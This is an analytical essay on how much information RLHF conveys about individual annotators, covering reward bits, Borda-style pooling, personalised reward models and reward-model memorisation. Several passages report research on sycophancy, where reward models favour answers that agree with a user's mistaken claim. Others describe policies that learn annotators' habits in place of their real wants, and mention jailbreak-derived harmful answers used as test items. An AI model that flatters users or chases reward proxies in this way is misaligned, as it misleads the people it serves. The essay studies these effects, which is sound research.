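The floor also assumes that samples are independent, that one judgment doesn't affect the next, and that the possible wants differ enough for the loss to distinguish them. Cao says that users of the theorem must check this last condition for each task. He leaves measuring human capacity to future work, so there is no value of C for a real team of annotators.

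Cao's theory includes neither individual annotators nor a separate reward model. By the data processing inequality, adding a reward model as a further stage could lower the capacity but not raise it. The limit applies to how well the feedback conveys what people really want. Cao treats anything else the language model learns from the feedback as a residual, and assumes it is small without deriving a limit for it. An annotator's habit, such as always picking the longer answer, may belong in that residual. The theorem is therefore compatible with a policy that learns its annotators' habits but not what they care about.

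*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) derives a similar lower bound for communication between agents with unequal memory, though its applications to AI alignment are largely qualitative.

### Does reinforcement learning absorb only one bit per answer?

A different argument puts the bottleneck in the reinforcement learning algorithm. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by John Schulman, is about LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Schulman's experiments, even the smallest add-ons matched full training when a model learned maths by reinforcement learning.

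He had expected this from counting bits. Supervised training has a target for every token, so the information in an example grows with its length. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn from how well a whole answer did, which he estimated provides a roughly constant number of bits per answer. One of his runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on had 3 million parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, received 5.3 million bits.

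For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, Schulman's count is, if anything, too high. *sft v rl* (2025), a post that collects replies to Schulman, uses the data processing inequality to prove that one such reward carries at most 1 bit. It also finds that the rewards for K attempts at a problem with a single right answer together carry at most log2(K + 1) bits. For 32 attempts, that is about 5 bits rather than 32, which reduces Schulman's total from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The total falls further when the model rarely succeeds, because, as *bits per sample* points out, an outcome carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, each attempt carries at most 0.08 bits.

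*sft v rl* argues that the model's own answer determines the direction of an update, while the reward determines only whether the update happens and how large it is. Because the answer came from the model, it contains nothing new about the task. This was its reply to the objection that an update must contain more than one bit because each answer changes millions of weights.

But the one-bit figure comes from right-or-wrong rewards, and a reward model trained on comparisons gives a graded score. By the same proof, a score with b bits of precision can carry up to b bits per answer, so a 16-bit score could carry up to 16. If the algorithm uses a separate reward for each token, the limit grows with the length of the answer. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) reports a different limit, which Yingru Li derived for methods that use a single advantage per answer. It is the base-2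 log of the batch size, or 9 bits for a batch of 512. Schulman's constant therefore describes maths training fairly well but is too low as a limit for RLHF.

Even if RLHF passed on only one bit per scored answer, that limit wouldn't keep the nurse's leaning about sympathetic openings from getting through. InstructGPT's 250,000 scored answers would supply 250,000 bits, and describing her leaning takes only one bit, or a few to include its strength.

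A small amount of information can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on school maths problems to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% after supervised training of the same 13 parameters. The gain may be overstated, because the untrained model scored 88% on the same test in another of their comparisons. In that comparison, training 13 parameters still raised the average score over six maths tests from 40% to 50%.

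Morris and colleagues suggest that the reward separates signal from noise. Training repeatedly reinforces features of an answer that go with a high score, while the effects of other features cancel out over many samples. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, similarly argues that the bit count is correct, but that all the bits concern the rewarded task and are enough if the model could already almost do it. Signal here means anything that affects the score. If the nurse's taste lowers the score of sympathetic openings, training will reinforce plain ones just as it reinforces correct arithmetic.

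Tan and colleagues tested the bit count directly. They trained the same small add-on to a language model on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised training or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. Both versions were about equally accurate. The researchers measured how much better each version predicted its training answers than comparable new ones, and subtracted the same gap for models trained on other sums. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and GRPO about 57.

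In a second task, the training data contained secrets, such as a two-digit code for a made-up user, which the model could learn only by memorising. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none, even for codes that appeared 64 times in the data. GRPO sampled 1,536 attempts at each of those codes, and at most ten were correct. The model never produced any of the eight-digit secrets, so GRPO had no correct attempts to reward.

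Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't produce, but not what it can store about answers the model produces often. They used one small model, synthetic tasks and exact-match rewards, so their numbers won't apply to a learned reward model, but the distinction probably will. A policy regularly writes both sympathetic and plain openings, so the reward model can repeatedly score one kind higher. The policy is very unlikely to write the phone number from an answer the nurse once compared, unless it has already learned the number some other way.

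## What happens to one annotator's preferences when many are pooled?

When annotators disagree, a reward model that gives each answer a single score has to settle on some compromise between them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that training on pooled comparisons compromises between annotators by ranking answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions she was following.

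### Pooling as a vote

Suppose ten annotators judge three answers. From best to worst, six rank them A, B, C, and the other four B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats the others, and the scores that a Bradley-Terry model fits to these results, with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
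| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B. But the fitted model predicts that 58% would pick B over A. B scores well because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last.

Raising an answer's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the answer's predicted average win rate minus its actual one, so at the minimum the two must be equal for every answer. For example, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. These average 70%, as do B's actual win rates of 40% and 100%. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

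An answer's rank therefore depends on what annotators compare it with. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. With C and two near-copies of it included, B's average win rate rises to 85% and A's stays at 60%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models often write many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions sampled can change the learned rewards.

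Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Developers who merge judgments by majority vote before training get a different result. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C, so it comes first. The merged labels are the same as if all ten people had ranked the answers A, B, C, so the reward model can't learn anything about the four dissenters.

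The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal number for every pair, and a reward model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Borda count is therefore a good description of what pooling tends to do in real models, but a particular model may not follow it.

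### One annotator in forty

The example with three answers has a minority of 40%. For a minority of one, suppose the nurse's team compares pairs of answers that differ only in their openings, one plain and one sympathetic. The nurse's log-odds of picking the plain answer are 2, so she picks it with probability sigmoid(2), or 88%. Her 39 colleagues are indifferent and pick it half the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the plain answer's share of the picks is

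(0.881 + 39 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.5095

and the reward gap that fits this share is log(0.5095 / 0.4905), or about 0.038.

A reward difference of just 0.038 can let one annotator's taste nearly determine how the model opens its replies if the KL penalty is weak enough. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of a plain opening by e^(0.038 / beta), where beta is the strength of the penalty. This factor is about 2.1 at a beta of 0.05 and about 45 at 0.01. If the reference policy opened with sympathy 20% of the time, the new policy would do so about 10% of the time at a beta of 0.05 and 0.6% at 0.01.

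She can have this influence only because the other annotators have no preference. If each of them picked the sympathetic answer 51% of the time instead of 50%, they would cancel her influence completely.

Chance can also hide the nurse's effect. In the earlier estimate, 40 contractors each made about 80 comparisons between a sympathetic and a plain answer, or 3,200 in all. With 3,200 comparisons, chance typically moves the fitted gap by about 0.035. The nurse moves it by 0.038 on average over many training runs, so nobody could tell her effect from chance in a single run. Developers also often stop training a reward model early or penalise large scores, and either can keep a small gap from reaching its full size.

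Other features of the answers matter as well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how much the ideal policy changes the frequency of any behaviour:

change in frequency = Cov(behaviour, e^(r / beta)) / average of e^(r / beta)

The covariance and the average are both over the reference policy's answers. The behaviour becomes more common only if the answers that show it tend to have high values of e^(r / beta), for whatever reason. Suppose plain answers are usually shorter, and the team's preference for length gives the longer answers an advantage of 0.1. The policy will then probably open with sympathy more often, even though the nurse's judgments favour plain answers.

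The policy may also never reach the ideal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training improves the reward only slowly if a policy's answers all get similar rewards. A gap of 0.038 gives only a weak training signal. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the spread of the scores in a group of answers, but those answers usually differ in many ways that affect the score more than the opening does.

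So 2.1 and 45 come from an ideal case in which nothing competes with the nurse's preference. In practice, one person's quirk will usually have a much smaller effect.

### What the pooled score leaves out

Even in the ideal case, the nurse's effect on the score is limited. If she picked the plain answer every time, its share would rise to 51.25% and the gap to 0.05. The gap would stay at 0.05 even if she felt ten times more strongly.

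This can do harm when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users a little and hurts the poorer students a lot. The same limit can also stop a few people with extreme views from dominating the reward.

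The score also doesn't show how opinion is distributed. The nurse's team picked the plain answer 50.95% of the time, but a team on which all forty people very slightly preferred plain openings would produce the same figure. A gap of zero could mean that nobody cares or that the team is evenly split between two strong preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, distinguishing these two cases takes more than one comparison from each annotator, and under mild conditions two are enough.

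*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect on users with a case in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A policy that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the same 49% every time, while a policy that gives each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty leads to something like the first policy.

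Real reward models can clearly favor one answer even when annotators disagreed about which was better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside mild disagreements, annotators disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most were differences of taste rather than mistakes. A reward model they trained on merged helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average where annotators had agreed, and 1.22 points apart where they had disagreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of merged ones did not fix the problem.

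Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer for half the data and the more harmless answer for the other half. They tested reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, where the harmful answer had been obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, one trained on the helpfulness half did so in 52%, and one trained on both did so in 25%. The pooled model therefore only partly reflected each group's preferences. This result concerns two groups and reward models, so it provides little evidence about the effect of one dissenting annotator.

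### When differences cancel

Two people's opposite preferences can cancel exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. The pooled reward model scores both styles about the same and satisfies neither user. Similarly, a colleague who likes sympathetic openings as much as the nurse dislikes them would bring the gap back to zero if he judged as many such pairs as she did. If she judged twice as many as he did, about half of her influence would remain.

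Random inconsistency also tends to cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by how much people like them on average if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Slips of attention fit these conditions fairly well, but the nurse's dislike of sympathy doesn't, because it lowers her opinion of every sympathetic answer.

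Forty annotators are too few to reliably average out individual quirks. Suppose each one strongly likes or dislikes sympathetic openings, with log-odds of 2 or −2 decided by a coin toss. One side will typically outnumber the other by about six people, which leaves a reward gap of about 0.24. At a beta of 0.05, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the more popular opening by more than 100. With 4,000 annotators, the typical gap would be 0.024, and the odds would change by a factor of only 1.6. A small team can therefore pass on a preference that depends only on who happened to be hired, even though no member has much influence alone.

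### Shared shifts

More annotators don't help if they all lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions might cause such a shift. Annotators who spend long periods under stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the judgments come from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by d, the pooled chance rises by

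f × d

For example, if the state affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those judgments, the pooled chance rises from 50% to 53%. The reward gap is then about 0.12, and at a beta of 0.05 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 11.

The shift does not depend on whether annotators influence one another. If they work in clusters under the same conditions, the average shift stays the same but the data contain less independent information. With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the data are as informative as data from about 48 independent annotators. Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal the shift, because they may all have shifted in the same way.

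All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a way to audit it, but have not measured an effect in real RLHF data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from comparing chatbot answers. Their audit would check annotation records for preferences that drift during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts. Outsiders without those records could check whether a model is unusually validating when users are distressed but not when they ask neutral questions. That pattern could also have other causes, such as a company wanting a warmer model.

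The evidence is better for another shared habit, a preference for answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues note that this preference doesn't favour either side of a debate, so a dataset with prompts from both sides won't cancel it. They tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, as their theory predicts.

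The theory also shows that the direction depends on the average log-odds over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, so counting votes is not enough to predict it. The reward can favour correction even when annotators mildly prefer agreement in most pairs, if they overwhelmingly reject it in a few. Like the Borda theorem, this result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern.

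### When the prompt reveals who is asking

So far, we have assumed that everyone judges the same kinds of prompts, but in many datasets people write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a person's background can then affect both what they ask and which answers they prefer. Medical experts, for instance, ask about more specialised topics and may also prefer more technical answers.

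The reward model's input includes the prompt but not the annotator's name. If the nurse is the only person on the team who asks about dressing wounds, nearly all the judgments on that subject are hers. The reward gap in favour of plain openings could then be close to 2 for those questions, about 50 times the pooled value, because the indifferent colleagues who would have diluted it judged other prompts. The policy would be blunt about wounds and keep its usual manner elsewhere. How far the bluntness spreads depends on whether the reward model generalizes her preference to wounds, to medicine, or to all practical questions.

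Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the general idea on an extended version of Anthropic's data, with one simulated annotator who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about harmlessness. The reward models' input included which annotator had made each judgment. When each annotator had judged only their own type of prompt, the models predicted their choices on the other type with less than 55% accuracy, not much better than guessing. The models had failed to separate the annotator's aims from the type of prompt. Predictions improved when the prompts were mixed between the annotators during training, and also when the model was penalized for encoding which annotator a prompt came from.

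This experiment involved two sharply different aims, rather than forty people with slightly different tastes, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a nurse. Still, it shows why developers who want differences to cancel out should assign prompts at random. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that having people judge answers to their own prompts also makes models more inclined to agree with users, since a person with a mistaken belief may reward an answer that repeats it.

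### Keeping annotators apart

One way to keep annotators' differences from cancelling out is to use a reward model that records disagreement but not who disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A developer can then use the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly object to. With the pooled Anthropic data, one such model preferred the harmful answer in 13% of the jailbreak pairs, compared with 25% for the ordinary pooled model.

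Other methods need to know which judgments came from the same person. PEBS, which Raj (2026) introduced in *PEBS*, corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. Raj tested it on PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' answers from 0 to 100. The method starts with an ordinary pooled reward model and fits a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward + offset

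The offset is higher for generous raters, and the slope is steeper for people who put good and bad answers far apart. Someone who has rated only a few answers gives unreliable estimates, so PEBS moves each person's slope and offset towards the average:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of own estimate)

If the two variances are equal, w is a half and the final estimate is midway between the person's own estimate and the average. For someone who has given many ratings, the error is small, so w is close to 1.

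PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. The differences in offsets seem to be between individuals rather than groups, because age, region, education and politics explained almost none of the variation. Gender had a detectable effect but explained less than 2%.

For RLHF, though, the gain is less useful than it sounds. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, but an offset cancels out when the same person compares two answers. If the nurse marks everything ten points lower than her colleagues do, her choices between answers stay the same, so a reward model trained on comparisons has no such difference to correct. Raj also proves that PEBS can't change which answer scores higher for a given rater as long as the slope is positive. In both versions, the answer that people preferred scored higher 68.34% of the time. On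 MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between answers, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%. Raj correctly argues that the size of score gaps still matters when developers train a policy on them, but PEBS doesn't give the policy information about what the nurse likes and her colleagues don't.

Personalised reward models can do that. Barreto and colleagues train a set of features on everybody's judgments and give each person their own weights:

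r(answer, person) = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …

If one feature measured how sympathetic an opening is, the nurse could have a weight of −2 on it and her colleague a weight of 2, so the model would no longer have to average their preferences. For a new user, the model keeps the features fixed and learns only that user's weights, which takes a few comparisons. In practice, the features are whatever helps predict people's choices, and they may not be easy to name.

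Barreto and colleagues also study how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among annotators. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators cannot remove all the error in predicting new people's choices, but adding annotators can. Their error bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled person. This is nearly the opposite of having forty people each judge hundreds of prompts, and it would leave much less data about each annotator.

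*P-GenRM* (2026) uses a person's past choices and sorts people into typical profiles, which helps when a new user has given little feedback. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that giving a reward model the user's profile does not always help, and that the benefit depends on the underlying language model. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) recovered individual tastes they had planted in artificial data, but found no reliable gain from the individual part of their model on two real datasets.

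All these personalised methods are designed to preserve more of each annotator's preferences. The nurse's dislike of sympathetic openings was worth 0.038 in the pooled reward model, and it can be worth the full 2 in a model with her own weights. Whether her preference reaches a policy depends on how the developer uses the scores. A policy that adapts to each user could open plainly for the nurse and for new users whose choices resemble hers. But if the developer averages all forty people's rewards to train one policy, a plain opening is worth 2/40, or 0.05, barely more than in the pooled model.

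## What does a reward model retain about the people who trained it?

In theory, an ordinary reward model retains a little of each annotator's taste. In practice, this requires that annotators' judgments differ in consistent ways and that the model learn those differences without data on who made which judgment. Researchers have found consistent differences in many kinds of data, but there is much less evidence about whether reward models learn them.

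### Recognising an annotator

People who write training examples leave identifiable patterns in the text. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets written by crowdworkers. They trained BERT, an early language model, to identify each example's writer as one of the dataset's five most productive workers or "other". They scored it with F1, which is 1 if the model finds all of a worker's examples and never attributes anyone else's to that worker. The five workers' scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, which has about 11,000 questions by 132 workers, but all below 0.5 on MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 workers.

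The fingerprints also affected how well models did the task. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, a model was 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate on questions by five unfamiliar workers than on randomly selected ones. To check whether some workers simply wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of one productive worker's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that worker's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had previously lacked examples of how that worker wrote. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

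Annotators don't write the answers they compare, but in some datasets, including the PRISM ratings from 75 countries, they write the prompts. A reward model could therefore identify the nurse from her writing style as well as the topics she raises.

Annotators' judgments also reveal who made them, though this is hard to see in a single judgment. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in which the same four people judged every item and explained each judgment in their own words. In one dataset, the annotators decided whether a sentence followed from another sentence, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify which of the four people had given a particular label and explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

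Explanations of the same item tend to resemble each other, whoever writes them. To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues turned each item and each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scaled the vectors to length 1. They then subtracted the part of the response that pointed in the same direction as the item:

remainder = response − (response · item) × item

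The classifier picked the right person 56.5% of the time when given the remainder from one annotation, and 96.4% of the time when given the average remainder from 50 annotations by the same person. Averaging cancels out the subject matter, which changes from item to item, and leaves the person's habits.

Much of this fingerprint was in the explanations, which RLHF data usually don't contain. Writing style alone, such as length and the use of negation, identified the right person 50.2% of the time. Telling four people apart is also far easier than telling forty apart.

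An annotator's choices alone can still identify them. Suppose that, between a plain opening and a sympathetic one, the nurse picks the plain one 88% of the time and her colleagues pick it half the time. In ten such comparisons, she has an 89% chance of picking it at least eight times, and each colleague has a 5% chance. About two of her 39 colleagues would therefore do so by chance, but with the 80 comparisons in the earlier estimate, almost none would match her. Identifying someone this way requires a record of who made each choice, which ordinary reward models don't get.

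### Predicting one annotator's judgments

A model can often predict a person's judgments better when its input identifies that person. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave each annotator a vector that the model adjusts during training, much as it adjusts its word vectors. They also tried a second vector summarising the labels the person gave to other texts. On a dataset in which 1,481 people rated the sentiment of about 41 texts each, BERT's accuracy rose from 47% with the text alone to 65% with both vectors.

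With the vectors, the models learned about particular annotators, but this knowledge didn't extend to new ones. When Deng and colleagues tested the models on annotators missing from the training data, accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 44% with the text alone to between 37% and 41% with the vectors. On four other datasets, the vectors made little difference or made the results slightly worse.

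The same pattern appears in larger models built like reward models. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The datasets contain 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people in the United States. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each judgment, and repeated every experiment 30 times. The model's input was either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an ID number for the annotator, or with both.

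Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions of how people it had seen in training would judge new texts. An ID number for each person improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave no further benefit. Neither the details nor the ID noticeably improved predictions for people the model had not seen in training.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the gains from demographic details were largest for people with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education. There was no consistent gain for people who shared their combination with many others. The model seems to have used the details to identify individuals, and to have learned little about how age or race affects judgment.

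In a reward model, anything that singles out an annotator could work the same way, including the nurse's questions about dressing wounds.

### Ratings and comparisons

These studies may overstate how much a reward model could learn about a person, because most of them used ratings. If someone rates everything high, a model can use that habit to predict their ratings, but not their choices between two answers.

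The results of Deng and colleagues suggest that this accounts for much of the gain. On the sentiment task, the summary of a person's other labels alone raised accuracy to 63%, almost as high as both vectors together. That summary mainly records which labels the person tends to use.

In one of their datasets, which is closer to RLHF, 1,059 people read pairs of texts and said which was funnier, or called it a tie. The learned vector raised BERT's accuracy from 54% to 58%. The summary of past labels raised it by about 2 points, perhaps because some people declare ties more readily than others. Individual taste was still visible in these comparisons, but knowing who was judging helped much less than on the sentiment ratings, where using both vectors gave an 18-point gain.

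Separating individuals from groups needs a model that includes both. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of judgments about harmful language using regressions that were roughly of this form:

rating = effects of the text's features + effects of the annotator's characteristics + interactions + a number for this annotator + a number for this text

The model includes a number for each annotator that captures how severe that person is in general. Interactions allow a characteristic such as age to matter only for certain kinds of text. In the two datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the model included these numbers.

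Some interactions did remain. In POPQUORN, one of the two datasets, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. Comparisons can still reflect an interaction like this, because it changes how a person ranks a text with hateful words against one without. The method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so there may be weaker group differences that it did not detect. Orlikowski and colleagues also used offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, so the two studies are not fully independent reasons to doubt the importance of demographics.

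### Annotators disagree with themselves

A reward model can learn the nurse's taste only to the extent that she judges consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated on the 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

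They found similar inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and rated a reworded version 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict which PluriHarms annotators would be inconsistent, but demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation. Developers therefore can't screen out inconsistent annotators by choosing people with a certain background. The study did not test whether the same people stay inconsistent over time, so inconsistency could be a lasting trait that these variables don't predict.

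Annotators with above-average inconsistency were also more lenient. They rated harm about 13 points lower than the others, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the link is real, these annotators' errors don't simply cancel out, and a pooled reward model would be somewhat more permissive because of them.

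These findings are compatible with the fingerprints that Chen and colleagues found, because a person can be unreliable on any one item and still show clear habits across fifty items. Inconsistency mainly weakens the signal. If the nurse chose at random in a third of her comparisons, she would pick plain openings 75% of the time instead of 88%. Her effect on the pooled reward gap would fall from 0.038 to about 0.025, and detecting her preference would take a little over twice as many comparisons.

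Some inconsistency may follow a pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained annotators concerns changes within a person, whereas earlier work studied stable differences between people. If the nurse objects to sympathy only at the end of a long shift, the reward model may learn a preference that comes from her long shifts and that she doesn't hold on other days.

### Testing a reward model on people it has not met

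The models discussed so far were either given the annotator's identity or trained to infer it. Ouyang and colleagues ran an experiment that is more relevant to ordinary RLHF, because its reward models received only prompts, answers and choices. They left a fifth of their contractors out of training. The reward models predicted the choices of the 32 or so people in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4), and those of the eight left out with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9).

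Guessing would score 50%, so the models beat chance by 22.4 points on people in the training data and by 19.6 points on people who had contributed nothing to it. About seven eighths of what they had learned therefore carried over to new people.

A reward model could reach even 72.4% without any information about individual annotators. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice, regardless of who was judging, would score between 73% and 84%, depending on whether disagreement was concentrated in a few comparisons or spread evenly.

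The remaining gap of 2.8 points could have several causes. The models may have learned tastes that were common among the 32 people but rarer among the other eight. They may also have memorised particular comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe the higher figure as accuracy on "the preferences of labelers in their training set", which might include choices the models had trained on.

Their reward models could memorise training data. When the researchers shuffled all the pairwise comparisons together, a model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several closely related comparisons. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking together.

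An individual annotator could still influence the scores despite the small gap. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a shift of 0.038 affects it only when the two answers are almost tied. The nurse could therefore shift the scores in every comparison of openings and barely change the accuracy. OpenAI's screening test probably also made the contractors easier to predict from one another than members of the public would be.

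The annotators in PRISM are far more varied. Raj trained the pooled reward model for PEBS on data from 1,113 of them, and it predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. That is lower than InstructGPT's 69.6%, but PRISM's annotators also chose what to ask about, so the difference may come from the prompts as much as from the people.

### What reward models memorise

The most direct evidence comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), which measured counterfactual memorisation in reward models using two datasets. The first was PRISM, which has 57,900 preference pairs derived from about 1,400 people's ratings. The second was part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 people from India and the United States. In PRISM, the answers to a person's opening prompt came from a pool of 21 language models. In Community Alignment, a single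 model wrote all the answers, and people picked the best of four.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset, each with a different subset of the people. Every person's data were in 20 of the training sets and missing from the other five. For each pair of answers, they calculated

memorisation = average P(chosen answer wins) with the pair in training − average P(chosen answer wins) without it

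P is the probability, from the Bradley-Terry formula, that the chosen answer wins. If P is 0.9 for models that trained on a pair and 0.6 for models that didn't, the pair's memorisation is 0.3.

Most pairs had low memorisation, because the models predicted them well either way. To find out what distinguished the others, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from features such as the difference in length between the answers, along with what the datasets recorded about the annotators. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. The table shows the average size of the contribution from several groups of features. Larger numbers mean the group mattered more to the prediction.

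| What the features describe | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.45 | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| The person, such as age or education | 0.06 | 0.19 |

#### Strong preferences

On pairs they had trained on, the reward models fitted strong preferences much better than weak ones, but the strength of the preference made much less difference on pairs they had not seen. They had learned to give the answers in those particular training pairs scores that were far apart, without learning to recognise a strong preference between new answers.

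Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because a good reward model would apply general rules to easy cases and memorise only close ones. They suggest that the training loss encourages this misallocation, since widening the score gap on easy pairs is a safe way to lower the loss.

The researchers included the strength of people's preferences in the training loss for PRISM, which may have contributed to the result. They couldn't do this for Community Alignment, which records only people's first choice, but the pattern appeared there too. They estimated strength in that dataset from prompts that several people had answered, so a "strong" preference there is one that most people shared. The Community Alignment result therefore doesn't show that a reward model would retain one annotator's unusually strong preference.

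#### Which model wrote the answer

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models were never given the language models' names, but they detected differences in style and gave higher scores to answers from the language models that people generally liked. If somebody preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models usually predicted that choice incorrectly unless they had trained on it.

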